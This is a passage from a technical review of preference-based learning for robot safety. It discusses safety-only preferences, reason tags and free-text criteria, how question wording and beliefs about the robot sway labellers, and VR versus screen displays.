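The roughly 97% figure from Lin and Brown's conference slides matches these averages. The oracle's average cost was 0.01, so both versions came close to that cost without access to the safety cost. They earned 7% to 8% less reward than the oracle and 11% to 12% less than SOPL.

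The result was weaker than the average in Reach, the only environment where hazards change position. Safe-VPL cut the cost there by 83%, but its remaining cost was about seven times that of SOPL, and Safe-CPL's was about three times as high. The gap mostly closed when the controller could practise in the simulator instead of learning only from recordings. SOPL's cost in Reach was then 0.083, compared with 0.124 for Safe-VPL and 0.074 for Safe-CPL, and both versions earned more reward than SOPL.

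SOPL and reward combination at $\omega = 0.5$ use almost the same training procedure, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of asking people about safety. SOPL, which uses safety-only preferences, did better on average, with a reward of 1.04 against 0.82 and a cost of 0.01 against 0.05. Separate safety preferences helped when the learning method was simple. The two-level method, using only ordinary preferences, closed about half of the reward gap and between half and three-quarters of the cost gap.

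The researchers also tested uneven data, where one goal supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. Averaged over ten values of the weight $\omega$, reward combination's reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Safe-VPL barely changed. Safe-CPL's average cost doubled to 0.04, mostly because of HalfCheetah, where it rose from 0.026 to 0.136. Averaging over all ten weights makes reward combination look worse than it would after tuning, but tuning requires some measure of safety, which the designer is assumed to lack.

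The main experiments used 160,000 or 320,000 comparisons per environment. At three seconds per comparison, the fastest pace of the contractors in the 2017 study, people would need about 130 to 270 hours to make that many. Using fewer comparisons mainly made the policies less safe.

### When labellers disagree about danger

People differ in what feels safe, as the exoskeleton wearers did. If one group of labellers doesn't mind the forklift lane, the lower level may learn a skill that drives through it. The controller is likely to choose that skill, because it receives only the task's reward and the shortcut earns four times as much as the aisle. A single pooled reward would still rank the lane low if most people avoided it. The feature that protects Ben's minority goal could therefore preserve a minority's tolerance for danger too.

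Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked annotators whether a planned driving path added any threat compared with an expert's path. Three researchers on the project agreed on 79% of the scenes. Annotators from outside the project were less consistent and had trouble picturing the car's motion from a path drawn on an image.

The same study suggests that overall judgements can miss danger. When asked directly about threats, annotators judged that 40% of the paths in the highest of ten bands of overall human ratings added one. Part of this gap may arise because raters had scored only a few of the paths a planner could take. Annotators were also told to look for every plausible threat, so the 40% isn't a rate of dangerous driving. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that safety dominates people's overall judgements.

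### Dangers missing from the clips

Labellers can't reveal a view about a hazard they never see. Kim and colleagues note the same problem with demonstrations, where the data can't show which of two possible rules is right if the rules differ only in situations the expert never visits. Lin and Brown avoided this problem by training agents without any safety penalty for half of each data-collection run, which filled the recordings with violations. A project working with real robots would have to find another source of unsafe clips. Asking people explicitly about safety wouldn't solve the problem if they answered only about the clips they were shown.

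One response is to treat everything unfamiliar as unsafe. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, allow only policies whose average behaviour is a mixture of the safe demonstrations. This guarantees safety if the demonstrations were safe, but may rule out harmless behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

### Graded harms

A single large penalty suits a rule that nobody may break, but it works less well when people tolerate a little risk. Lindner and colleagues prove that under a limit on total cost, there may be no single penalty that gives the right behaviour on two different tasks.

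For example, the box-carrying robot's even mix of fast and slow crossings is optimal under a fixed penalty only if that penalty is exactly 0.6 per near miss. For urgent boxes, whose time counts double, the penalty would have to be 1.2. So no single penalty fits both kinds of box, even though the limit is the same for both.

Lin and Brown propose two extensions. If harms vary in severity, the crowd can still agree to avoid any step whose cost is above some high threshold. The method should then filter out severe harms, but it offers no such assurance about milder ones. If people instead accept different total amounts of cost, the shared rule becomes the most permissive labeller's limit:

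$$\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) \le \max_z \zeta_z,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step and $\zeta_z$ is the total that labeller $z$ will accept. If three people accept costs of 1, 2 and 10, the shared limit is 10. This is the most that all three agree on, but it gives the cautious labellers little protection.

Switching between skills can break even that limit. Suppose one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step of a two-step run and another incurs a cost of 1 at the second step. Each stays within a limit of 1, but a controller that switches from the first skill to the second after one step incurs a total cost of 2. Lin and Brown suggest making the controller keep each skill for a fixed number of steps. Keeping one skill for the whole run restores the limit, but the controller can then no longer combine skills within a run. Lin and Brown describe this discussion as heuristic.

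### From computed preferences to human ones

Lin and Brown say they don't know whether a shared safety rule would emerge from real people's answers. When they randomly flipped some of the computed preferences, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed, so a designer who watched only the task score could miss the problem.

Studies that replace computed labels with human ones give mixed results, and they measure learning performance, not safety. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average task scores across seven datasets of 78.6 with computed labels and 75.5 with human ones. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), none of the methods predicted crowd-sourced preferences well. The researchers suspect the crowd's preferences varied too much for a single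 reward model, the problem Lin and Brown's encoder is meant to solve.

Without a simulator's cost counter, it is also hard to tell whether the method has found a safety rule or some other preference that the labellers share. Lin and Brown suggest evaluating the trained policy on the shared objective by asking people for more preferences. Someone would still have to ask about safety, though after training and about far fewer clips.

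## Asking people to give a reason or name the criterion

People can raise safety themselves if the question allows it. Nayak and colleagues let labellers explain each choice with tags from a fixed list. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let labellers name the criteria on which they compared two recordings. Both studies report that robots succeeded more often, but the evidence on safety is weaker. Using tags was associated with slightly wider clearance from obstacles in a simulator, and *Freeform Preference Learning* has no separate count of collisions or damage.

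### One answer in two designs

In the earlier box-carrying example, the robot in clip A is faster but passes close to a person, while in clip B it keeps its distance. The labeller thinks "B, because A passed too close".

With fixed tags, the labeller watches two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, picks the one they prefer and ticks one or more reasons, such as safety, smoothness, predictability, legibility (how easily an onlooker can tell what the robot intends) or efficiency. With free criteria, the labeller watches two full recordings side by side, types in their own criteria and picks a recording for each one. For example, they might pick recording B for "distance from people" and recording A for "speed".

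| | Fixed tags | Free criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | "B", with 1 for "safe clearance" and 0 for every other tag | "Distance from people: B" and "speed: A" |
| What the reward model predicts | The choice, and the tags on the chosen clip | The winner on each criterion |
| What the policy receives | One learned reward, added to the task reward | A score for each criterion, written into its instructions |

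Each format loses some information. The tag describes B, so it records the complaint about A only through the comparison. An unticked tag counts as a "no", even if the labeller just skipped it. The free criteria record that A was faster, but not that distance mattered more to the labeller than speed. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the two later, when choosing what scores the robot should aim for.

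### Training with tags

Nayak and colleagues use a small neural network that turns the measurements at each moment, such as progress and distance to obstacles, into an internal summary. One output computes the reward from this summary. Another takes the summary's average over the clip and gives each tag a probability. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} = -\sum_k \big[c_k \ln \hat c_k + (1-c_k)\ln(1-\hat c_k)\big].$$

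The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on choices. The second term is averaged over all answers, where $c_k$ is 1 if the labeller ticked tag $k$ and $\hat c_k$ is the predicted probability that they ticked it. The third term penalises rewards that are large or change sharply from one moment to the next.

If the model gives "safe clearance" a probability of 0.3 for clip B, that tag adds 1.20 to the reason loss, or 0.24 after weighting. Training on this term raises the probability and pushes the network to represent clearance in the shared summary. The reward output may or may not depend on that information, because the term doesn't train it to give clearance a higher reward. DROPJ's safety answers, in contrast, directly set how strongly a choice counts.

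The policy steers a simulated off-road robot to a goal around obstacles. It trains on the task reward plus the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. The task reward already penalised collisions and driving close to obstacles. The paper doesn't say how many people gave the 350 answers behind the learned reward.

The table compares four versions of the loss. Clearance is the smallest distance to an obstacle during a run, in the simulator's units. Success means reaching the goal without a collision. The last column shows how often three annotators preferred a policy's run in a matched pair, without knowing which policy produced which run.

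| Reward weight | Reward model trained on | Clearance | Success | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Choices | 1.82 | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Choices and tags | 1.90 | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Choices, with smoothing | 1.80 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | Choices and tags, with smoothing | 1.99 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choices | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Choices and tags | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
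| 0.2 | Choices, with smoothing | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | Choices and tags, with smoothing | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding tags increased average clearance in all four like-for-like comparisons, by 0.08 to 0.23. The two gains at a reward weight of 0.2 are larger than the reported spreads, while the two at 0.1 fall within them. The success rate rose in three comparisons and fell in the fourth, from 81.7% to 73.3%. The success rates and their spreads appear to be calculated from two batches of 30 runs each. If so, the largest gain from tags was from 40 to 44 successes out of 60.

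Tags made the annotators like the robot's driving much more when the reward model was trained without smoothing, but made no difference when it was trained with smoothing. Perhaps a reward model trained on so few answers is erratic, and adding a term for either tags or smoothing steadies it. Shuffling the tags among the answers before training would test this. If the robot still improved, the improvement wouldn't depend on the content of the reasons.

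### Tying the reward to the reason

Other methods let the reason change the reward more directly. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people who compared driving clips which of seven features was most responsible for their preference. One feature was distance to other cars. They assumed that people name feature $f$ with probability

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i |\Delta_i|}},$$

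where $\theta_f$ is the feature's weight in the reward, $\Delta_f$ is how much the clips differ on it, and $\beta$ is how reliably people answer. An answer of "distance" therefore raises the estimated weight on distance itself.

The formula also suggests that asking for a reason is more useful when the considerations favour the same option than when they conflict. In the box-carrying example, time counts for 0.6 in favour of A and the near miss for 0.5 in favour of B. With $\beta = 1$, the labeller picks A with probability σ(0.6 − 0.5) = 0.52 and names time with the same probability, so the choice and the reason both measure the same difference. If B is instead both faster and free of near misses, the choice depends on the sum, 1.1, and doesn't show how much each consideration counts. The reason still depends on their difference, so the two answers together are enough to recover both weights.

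In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of confusion with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. Their method uses a language model to turn the reason, "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. They then train the reward model to explain the choice with the part of each clip's representation that lies along that direction, and penalise differences in reward that come from the rest of the representation.

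For one picking task, the reward model ranked 60% of test pairs correctly without reasons and 82% with this method. A simpler version, which added a loss for predicting choices from the reason but didn't separate out the rest, reached only 62%. That version resembles the tag loss above, which may help explain why tags helped so little once smoothing was added. However, a program supplied every choice and reason in these experiments, and for the cubes it always gave the true reason. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or costly.

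In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) collected written reasons for people's preferences. Two groups of 20 online participants each compared 20 pairs of clips of a simulated Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, moving among three people towards a goal. They had to imagine being the people in the scene and judge both their comfort and the robot's progress. One group could also write why they preferred a clip. GPT-4 translated these comments into judgements about speed, distance to people and distance to the goal.

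If a person answers "B, because A passed too close", it should report that a large distance to people was good. The program then finds the moment in B when the robot was farthest from people and raises the reward there, but it never marks the close pass in A.

The robot trained with written reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the other group's robot. When the researchers used only the safety-related reasons, the robot chose a stronger setting for keeping away from people, but they don't report its distances or collisions. GPT-4 misread some comments. In a check against a human reader, it identified features correctly 86% of the time, and about 12% of the features it reported weren't in the comment.

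### Criteria in the labeller's own words

Torne and colleagues train one reward model to score a recording on any criterion described in words. If $R(A \mid \ell)$ is clip A's score on criterion $\ell$, the loss for a pair adds up one Bradley-Terry term per criterion:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\ell} \ln \sigma\big(R(\text{winner} \mid \ell) - R(\text{loser} \mid \ell)\big).$$

The program drops ties. The model starts from a pretrained vision-language model, which receives camera images and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" What the model learns from the label "fast" can therefore also apply to a similar label like "speed", and vice versa.

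The policy learns to imitate every recorded run, good or bad, with the run's scores written into its instructions, rather than maximising these scores directly. An operator then asks for high scores. Zero is the average for the recordings and 1 is one standard deviation above it, so an operator who enters "distance from people: 2.0, speed: 0.0" is asking the robot to stay unusually far from people while moving at ordinary speed. Unlike a cost limit, this request does not cap how often the robot may pass too close.

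The researchers tested the method on a real Franka robot arm that had to put a cube in a chosen bowl, fold shorts, move toast onto a plate and set a table. In 20 trials per method on each task, its average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's. Policies trained the same way on a single judgement of "overall quality" succeeded 33% of the time.

The larger number of answers doesn't explain the gap. In the toast task, labellers gave about five judgements on each of 295 pairs. A policy trained instead on 1,492 overall judgements, each on a different pair, succeeded in only 10% of trials. PreSa's human test lacked this kind of control.

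The results also depend on how the policy uses the answers. In a simulated task with two objects, the full method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 18% when the researchers averaged the same criteria into one score and used it to weight the recordings during imitation. Separate scores also let the policy combine behaviours. In another simulated task, the recordings showed fast placements on a left peg but only slow ones on a right peg, and the policy learned to place quickly on the right. A robot might similarly learn to do a job carefully when it had only seen it done carelessly, though nobody tested that. The paper doesn't say whether people or a program labelled the simulated runs.

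The two-object task also comes closest to measuring safety, because dropping an object counted as failure. The method reached 84%, compared with 79% for an equal number of overall judgements, a gap smaller than the reported error. In the real table-setting task, robots trained only on success or failure often dropped plates. The researchers describe robots trained with their method as more careful, but they give no count of drops.

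### How often people bring up safety

Few published counts show how often people give safety as a reason. Nayak and colleagues don't report how often people ticked each tag. In Holk and colleagues' study, participants who could write comments gave a reason for 61% of the pairs on which they had a preference, but the researchers don't report how many comments concerned safety. They had also told those participants to consider comfort.

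The toast task best shows what people raise unprompted, because it was the only one of the four real tasks where labellers wrote their own criteria. The other three had fixed lists. The labellers used 41 labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics with 1,440 mentions in total. Plating quality had 288 mentions, hygiene 284 and speed 283. The other topics were smoothness, damage to the toast and damage to the environment.

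None of the six topics is about injury to people, which is unsurprising for an arm moving toast between a tray and a plate. The closest is hygiene, which was a concern when the robot used its gripper fingers instead of the spatula. An engineer listing safety tags could easily have missed it. But the labellers may not have been typical users. The paper credits three of the researchers with collecting the preferences and doesn't say how many people gave them.

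The label "destruction of environment" appeared only three times, and the policy's example instructions for this task include the other five topics but not environmental damage.

### Effort, hindsight and rare hazards

Torne and colleagues found that asking about several criteria was about 1.85 times faster per judgement than asking for one overall preference, because the labeller watches the videos only once. With five judgements per pair, however, each pair still takes about 2.7 times as long. Asking for reasons only some of the time could save effort. With reasons on a quarter of the pairs, the cube-picking reward model of Hwang and colleagues was 78% accurate, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons.

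Giving a reason may also make people choose more carefully. In a small pilot, Basu and colleagues estimated the reliability of people's choices at 5.65 when they also named a feature and 1.6 when they didn't. At those values, if two clips' scores differ by 0.5, people would pick the better one 94% of the time rather than 69%. But the program chose different clips for the two conditions, and the clips shown with the feature question differed from each other in fewer ways, which probably made them easier to compare.

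The reason a labeller gives after a choice may not be what caused it. A labeller who preferred B for its smooth path could also tick "safe clearance" because B did keep clear. The tag loss treats both ticks as equally genuine. Judging each criterion separately removes the need to justify an overall choice, although a labeller who likes B may still mark it as the winner on every criterion. Researchers could test whether a labeller's tags reflect real reasons by showing further pairs that differ only in clearance. If the "safe clearance" tag was a real reason, the labeller should usually choose the option with more clearance.

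Rare hazards are a problem for both tags and free-text reasons. If people tick a tag on 2% of 350 answers, the model has only seven positive examples to learn from, and it can reach 98% accuracy by always predicting that the tag is not ticked. Free text can make learning harder still by spreading those seven across phrases such as "too close" and "nearly hit him", which the model has to recognise as related. An explicit safety question at least gets an answer on every pair.

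More clips of near misses would help, but a real robot protected by a safety filter won't produce them. *Asking Smarter Questions* used simulated clips because arbitrary movements on the real arm would have been unsafe without a filter, and with a filter participants would have seen only acceptable behaviour.

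## Changing the wording, the instructions and what people believe about the robot

People who are asked about safety still have to decide what the question means and what to look for. If a robot cuts in front of a forklift without a collision, one labeller might call the clip safe because nothing was hit, while another might call it unsafe because the robot took a bad risk. Researchers have tried to steer judgements about clips by rewording the question, training labellers, showing them examples of the robot's driving, or naming a feature to watch. Each approach changed people's answers in at least one experiment, though rewording had a small and unpredictable effect. None of these experiments compared a safety question with a general one.

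### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether researchers could move people towards either of two ways of judging a clip. One is partial return, the clip's total reward $R(A)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. The other is regret, the shortfall from the best available choices. When every action has a predictable result,

$$\text{regret}(A) = V(\text{start}) - \big[R(A) + V(\text{end})\big],$$

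where $V$ is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given position. A clip of perfect choices has a regret of 0.

Participants judged clips of a delivery van on a grid. In a simplified version of the game, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, so its highest possible score is 45. In clip A it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin on the third. In clip B it drives three moves towards the destination.

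| | Reward in the clip | Most it can still earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 45 − 40 = 5 |
| Clip B | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

A labeller who judges by partial return prefers A with probability σ(1) = 0.73, while one who judges by regret prefers B with probability σ(5) = 0.99.

### Showing, training and rewording

The researchers first taught everyone the game's rewards, so they could calculate which clip each way of judging would favour. They then compared control groups with groups they had steered towards partial return or regret, using random assignment. They steered people in three ways:

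- In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's score or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use these numbers, and every group answered "Which shows better behavior?"
- In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the quantities, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named it, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" A follow-up taught the rule in the van game but used clips from a spaceship game with different rewards.
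- In the third, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

The table shows how often people's answers matched the intended way of judging. The last column shows whether rewards learned from the steered group's answers produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers.

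| Change | Intended judgement | People (steered / control) | Matching answers, control → steered | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | No |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes |
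| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Yes |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Yes |

Showing the numbers had a large effect, but it requires knowing the true reward, which is what preference learning is meant to learn. Training works without that knowledge, but the trained participants also answered a different question from the control group, so the gain isn't due to the training alone.

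In every control group, more answers matched regret than partial return. People who were asked a general question already tended to consider where the van was heading, and the researchers' plots suggest that they still did when asked about immediate outcomes. Training therefore had less scope to increase answers that matched regret, which may be why regret training had no effect in the spaceship game. The researchers also suspect fatigue, because people trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, although they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7 on average.

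Rewording the question raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points and slightly lowered agreement with regret. The paper's summary still lists the regret result as a trend in the intended direction. The partial return result is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the test treats more than 400 answers per group as independent, even though they came from nine people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

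In a follow-up, a van that entered a tunnel came out of another one at random, so a good decision could turn out badly. Asking about "better decision-making" lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though not significantly. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the reward in the clip and where the van ended up. It had no significant effect of that kind, but by one measure it moved answers significantly towards regret. The researchers had chosen the wordings by voting among themselves, and these results suggest they should have tested the wordings on labellers first.

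### When matching answers teach the wrong reward

Training people on partial return in the van game made their answers match the intended rule much more often, but the learned rewards did not improve. The researchers attributed this to the choice of clips. If a reward model adds 2 to the reward for every move, clips of equal length keep the same ranking. But an ordinary move now has a reward of 1 instead of -1, so a van can do better by driving around forever than by reaching its destination. Pairs in which one van finishes early can correct this error, because the two clips contain different numbers of moves.

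To test this explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached its destination early and had a program label them. The learned rewards then produced near-optimal driving more often. So even consistent answers to a well-chosen question can lead to a bad policy if the clips leave something out.

The "yes" entries in the table's last column also need some caution, because the researchers judged them by looking at performance curves, without a significance test. In two rows, the learned reward improved even though the share of matching answers fell slightly. The improvement may be noise, or the steering may have changed the answers in a way this share doesn't measure.

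### What people believe the robot can do

A labeller who judges decisions has to imagine what the robot will do after the clip ends. The regret formula assumes that the robot will act perfectly from then on. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes a model in which labellers judge each action by how well they expect this particular robot to act afterwards.

The paper gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Suppose that getting through on the cliff road is worth 1, going over the edge is worth −1, and taking the longer road is worth 0. If the car goes over with probability $p$, the cliff road is worth $1 - 2p$ on average. A labeller who thinks $p$ is 0.1 values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it. But if the car actually goes over 60% of the time, that road is worth −0.2, and training on the labeller's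 preference sends a poor driver along the cliff, even if the clip shows flawless driving. If a labeller instead underrates a good driver, training keeps the car on the longer road.

The paper also proves that if the labeller misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total return, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later steps. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 2. The proof assumes noiseless answers and a policy that learns each situation separately, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

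The researchers then varied both belief and ability in a small grid world with a goal and two cliff squares. A simulated labeller gave the preferences, assuming that the robot moved at random some fraction of the time. The table shows the average return of the trained policy.

| Labeller assumes | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
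| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was a robot that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when the labeller assumed it was perfect. Overrating the clumsier robots led them to walk near the cliffs and often fall off, but with 30% random moves, assuming perfection lowered the average return by only 0.37. Underrating a perfect robot reduced its return by more than half. Average return doesn't show how often each robot fell, which a designer who cared mainly about safety would want to know.

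### Showing people a good or a bad driver

The same study tested whether beliefs affect people's preferences. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips from CARLA, a driving simulator. Every clip showed legal driving, and both cars in a pair followed the same route for the same length of time, but one drove faster in a way that left less room for error. In one pair, a car waited behind a slow vehicle in the first clip and overtook it in the second.

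The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking successfully. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then wrote down which skills the car should learn. The control group saw no video. All three groups received instructions explaining that their answers would help improve a self-driving car.

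People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). This delta means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the person who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it is unclear whether the good driver made people bolder, the crashes made them more cautious, or both.

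The analysis used 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited. Most of the rest had failed attention checks. It also kept only the answers people gave with extreme confidence. If a video changed how confident people were about certain pairs, the groups' remaining answers may be about different clips, which would distort the comparison. The crash video may also have made people think about accidents in general, although their written comments suggest it lowered their opinion of this car. The researchers did not train a policy on the human answers.

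They recommend telling labellers about a robot's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. They would consider it manipulation if the examples were unrepresentative, for instance if a designer hid the failures to get labels that favour bolder behaviour. Even representative examples can miss rare failures. If a car crashes on one drive in a hundred, five drives chosen at random will show no crash 95% of the time, so labellers would also need to be told the crash rate.

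### Naming the feature to watch

Labellers can also miss something because they are watching too many things at once. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* picks out a feature the robot has learned badly, such as its distance from a person, and asks people to concentrate on it. It gives each feature $l$ an attention level $\beta_l$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,\big[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)\big]\Big).$$

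Here $\phi_l(A)$ is the amount of the feature in clip A, and $w_l$ is its weight in the reward. If the labeller ignores a feature, that feature's attention level is zero and it drops out of the sum.

In the box-carrying example, the labeller slightly prefers the fast clip. When told to ignore time, the labeller chooses the slow clip with probability 0.62, despite minding a near miss just as much as before.

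The calculation goes wrong if people don't follow the instruction. Suppose the labeller still considers time, but the program is designed for labellers who ignore it. The program would treat a slight preference for the clip with the near miss as evidence that the labeller mildly likes near misses.

The method also changes which pairs people see. It first estimates a weight for each feature from demonstrations of the task. It keeps the weights for features it learned well from the demonstrations, discards them for features it learned badly and sets them near zero for features that don't matter. It then picks the pair of clips whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty, which favours clips that differ in a badly learned feature.

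In tests with a simulated labeller, this choice of starting estimates improved the learned reward's score by an average of 13% after five questions. The largest gain was 31%, after four questions, in a task where the demonstrations had poorly taught both the distance to keep from a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. Instructions to focus on the badly taught features helped less over time. When there was one badly taught feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against everything else.

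In the coffee-carrying test, 12 people each tried the old and new starting estimates with and without an instruction. The instruction explained that the robot was uncertain about its distance to the laptop or the person, and asked participants to "focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." After ten questions per task, the new estimates and the instruction each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. The instruction also cut participants' average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100.

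The instruction's benefit may not come entirely from its wording, because in this method an instruction also changes how the program interprets the answers and which pairs it selects. Some participants found the instruction restrictive. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features on their own.

### Pointing out details on the screen

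A display can direct attention without telling people what to prefer. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) built an interface for comparing videos of a robot arm moving cans. Its buttons jump to moments such as collisions, and its charts show when a clip is unusual in some respect, such as the distance the arm travelled.

The researchers first interviewed 12 people who had used a plain interface. All of them named safety or efficiency as their top priority, but one had missed a minor collision between a can and the table. Another first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, but cared less about this after seeing that the robot could still pick it up. What people learn about a robot's abilities can change how serious a mistake seems, even when nobody is trying to influence them.

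In the main study, 42 people each judged 105 pairs, and half of the people used the new interface. When a pair came up again, those using the new interface gave the same answer 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those using the plain one. They also took longer, about 31 minutes compared with 23. The new interface also changed the order of the pairs and gave feedback on consistency, so the highlighted details may not explain the whole improvement. Consistency is an incomplete test of quality, because an interface that draws attention to every collision could lead people to give collisions too much weight every time.

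### From these studies to a safety question

A safety question would probably change some answers, since people in these experiments who had learned the same rewards judged clips differently under different instructions. The experiments give little basis for predicting how large the change would be. The wording about decision-making did not reliably change how often people judged by the quality of decisions, and a safety question could similarly fail to make people judge by safety.

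"Which clip is safer?" could refer to either the outcome or the robot's decisions. The two labellers in the car-racing study seem to have faced this ambiguity when one counted driving close to the edge as safe and the other did not. A designer could instead ask either whether the robot hit or nearly hit anything, or whether it took an unacceptable risk. Neither effect has been tested, but the first question would probably give more consistent answers, and the second should catch more danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

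It is also uncertain how beliefs about the robot would affect answers about safety. The driving study asked for overall preferences and told people that their answers would improve the car, which encouraged them to think about its future behaviour. The question "Is this clip safe?" directs attention to what the car did, so beliefs might matter less. But a person who expects the car to swerve could still call a clean overtake unsafe.

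The studies also leave a gap in the evidence on how people treat obvious danger. In the van game, the worst outcome was hitting a sheep, which carried a penalty of 50 and ended the drive. The researchers excluded anyone who ever preferred a clip that ended this way to one that didn't, along with people who scored poorly on a comprehension test. In the rewording experiment, these rules removed 33 of 60 participants. The driving study excluded people who didn't strongly and confidently reject a crash and running a red light. Such rules sensibly remove careless answers, but they also remove anyone whose view of danger might have depended on the question.

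### Improving an answer or supplying one

Guidance improves an answer when it helps people apply a standard they already hold. The interviewee who missed a collision had named safety or efficiency as the top priority, like everyone else. If that person cared about collisions, a button that jumps to the impact would show them something they would have wanted to know. Accurate information about how often a car crashes also helps someone decide whether an overtake is worth the risk.

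When instructions tell people what should count, their answers come partly from the designer. Participants trained on partial return learned that the better path is the one with the higher score so far. They followed this rule in about three-quarters of their answers, but rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7. Those trained on regret rated their agreement with their own rule at 6.3. The first group's answers are therefore poor evidence of what they would have chosen without the training.

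*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* aims to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. In that study, as in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the researchers supplied the goal and could check the result against it. When people judge a real robot by their own views of safety, researchers have no known answer to check against. A shift in labels could mean either that people noticed a danger or that they were following instructions.

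Giving labellers the standard can be the right choice, as when a warehouse has a minimum clearance rule and needs them to apply it, whatever distance they would accept themselves. But a designer who wants to learn what distance people accept should show them the clearance in each clip and let them decide how much it matters. Asking them afterwards whether they agree with their own answers, as the van study did with its rules, would help show whether the guidance had influenced them too much.

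## Showing the same robot in virtual reality and on a screen

A video on an ordinary screen has no depth, so a labeller may misjudge how close a robot comes to a person. A virtual reality (VR) headset places the labeller inside the scene. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this changes people's judgements. The researchers showed 31 people the same pairs of clips in VR and in two kinds of video, then trained a policy on the answers from each display. People's answers matched between any two displays only 67% to 69% of the time, and the robot drove differently under each policy. However, the display may explain much less of these differences than the results suggest, because the researchers did not measure how often people contradict themselves on a single display and apparently trained only one policy per display.

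### Three views of one robot

The clips showed a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, driving around boxes to a goal with a person standing nearby. The researchers trained four policies to do this task in different ways. For each pair of clips, they ran two of the four from the same start to the same goal, so the clips differed only in how the robot got there. They discarded runs in which the robot hit something or crossed its own path, and kept 500 pairs.

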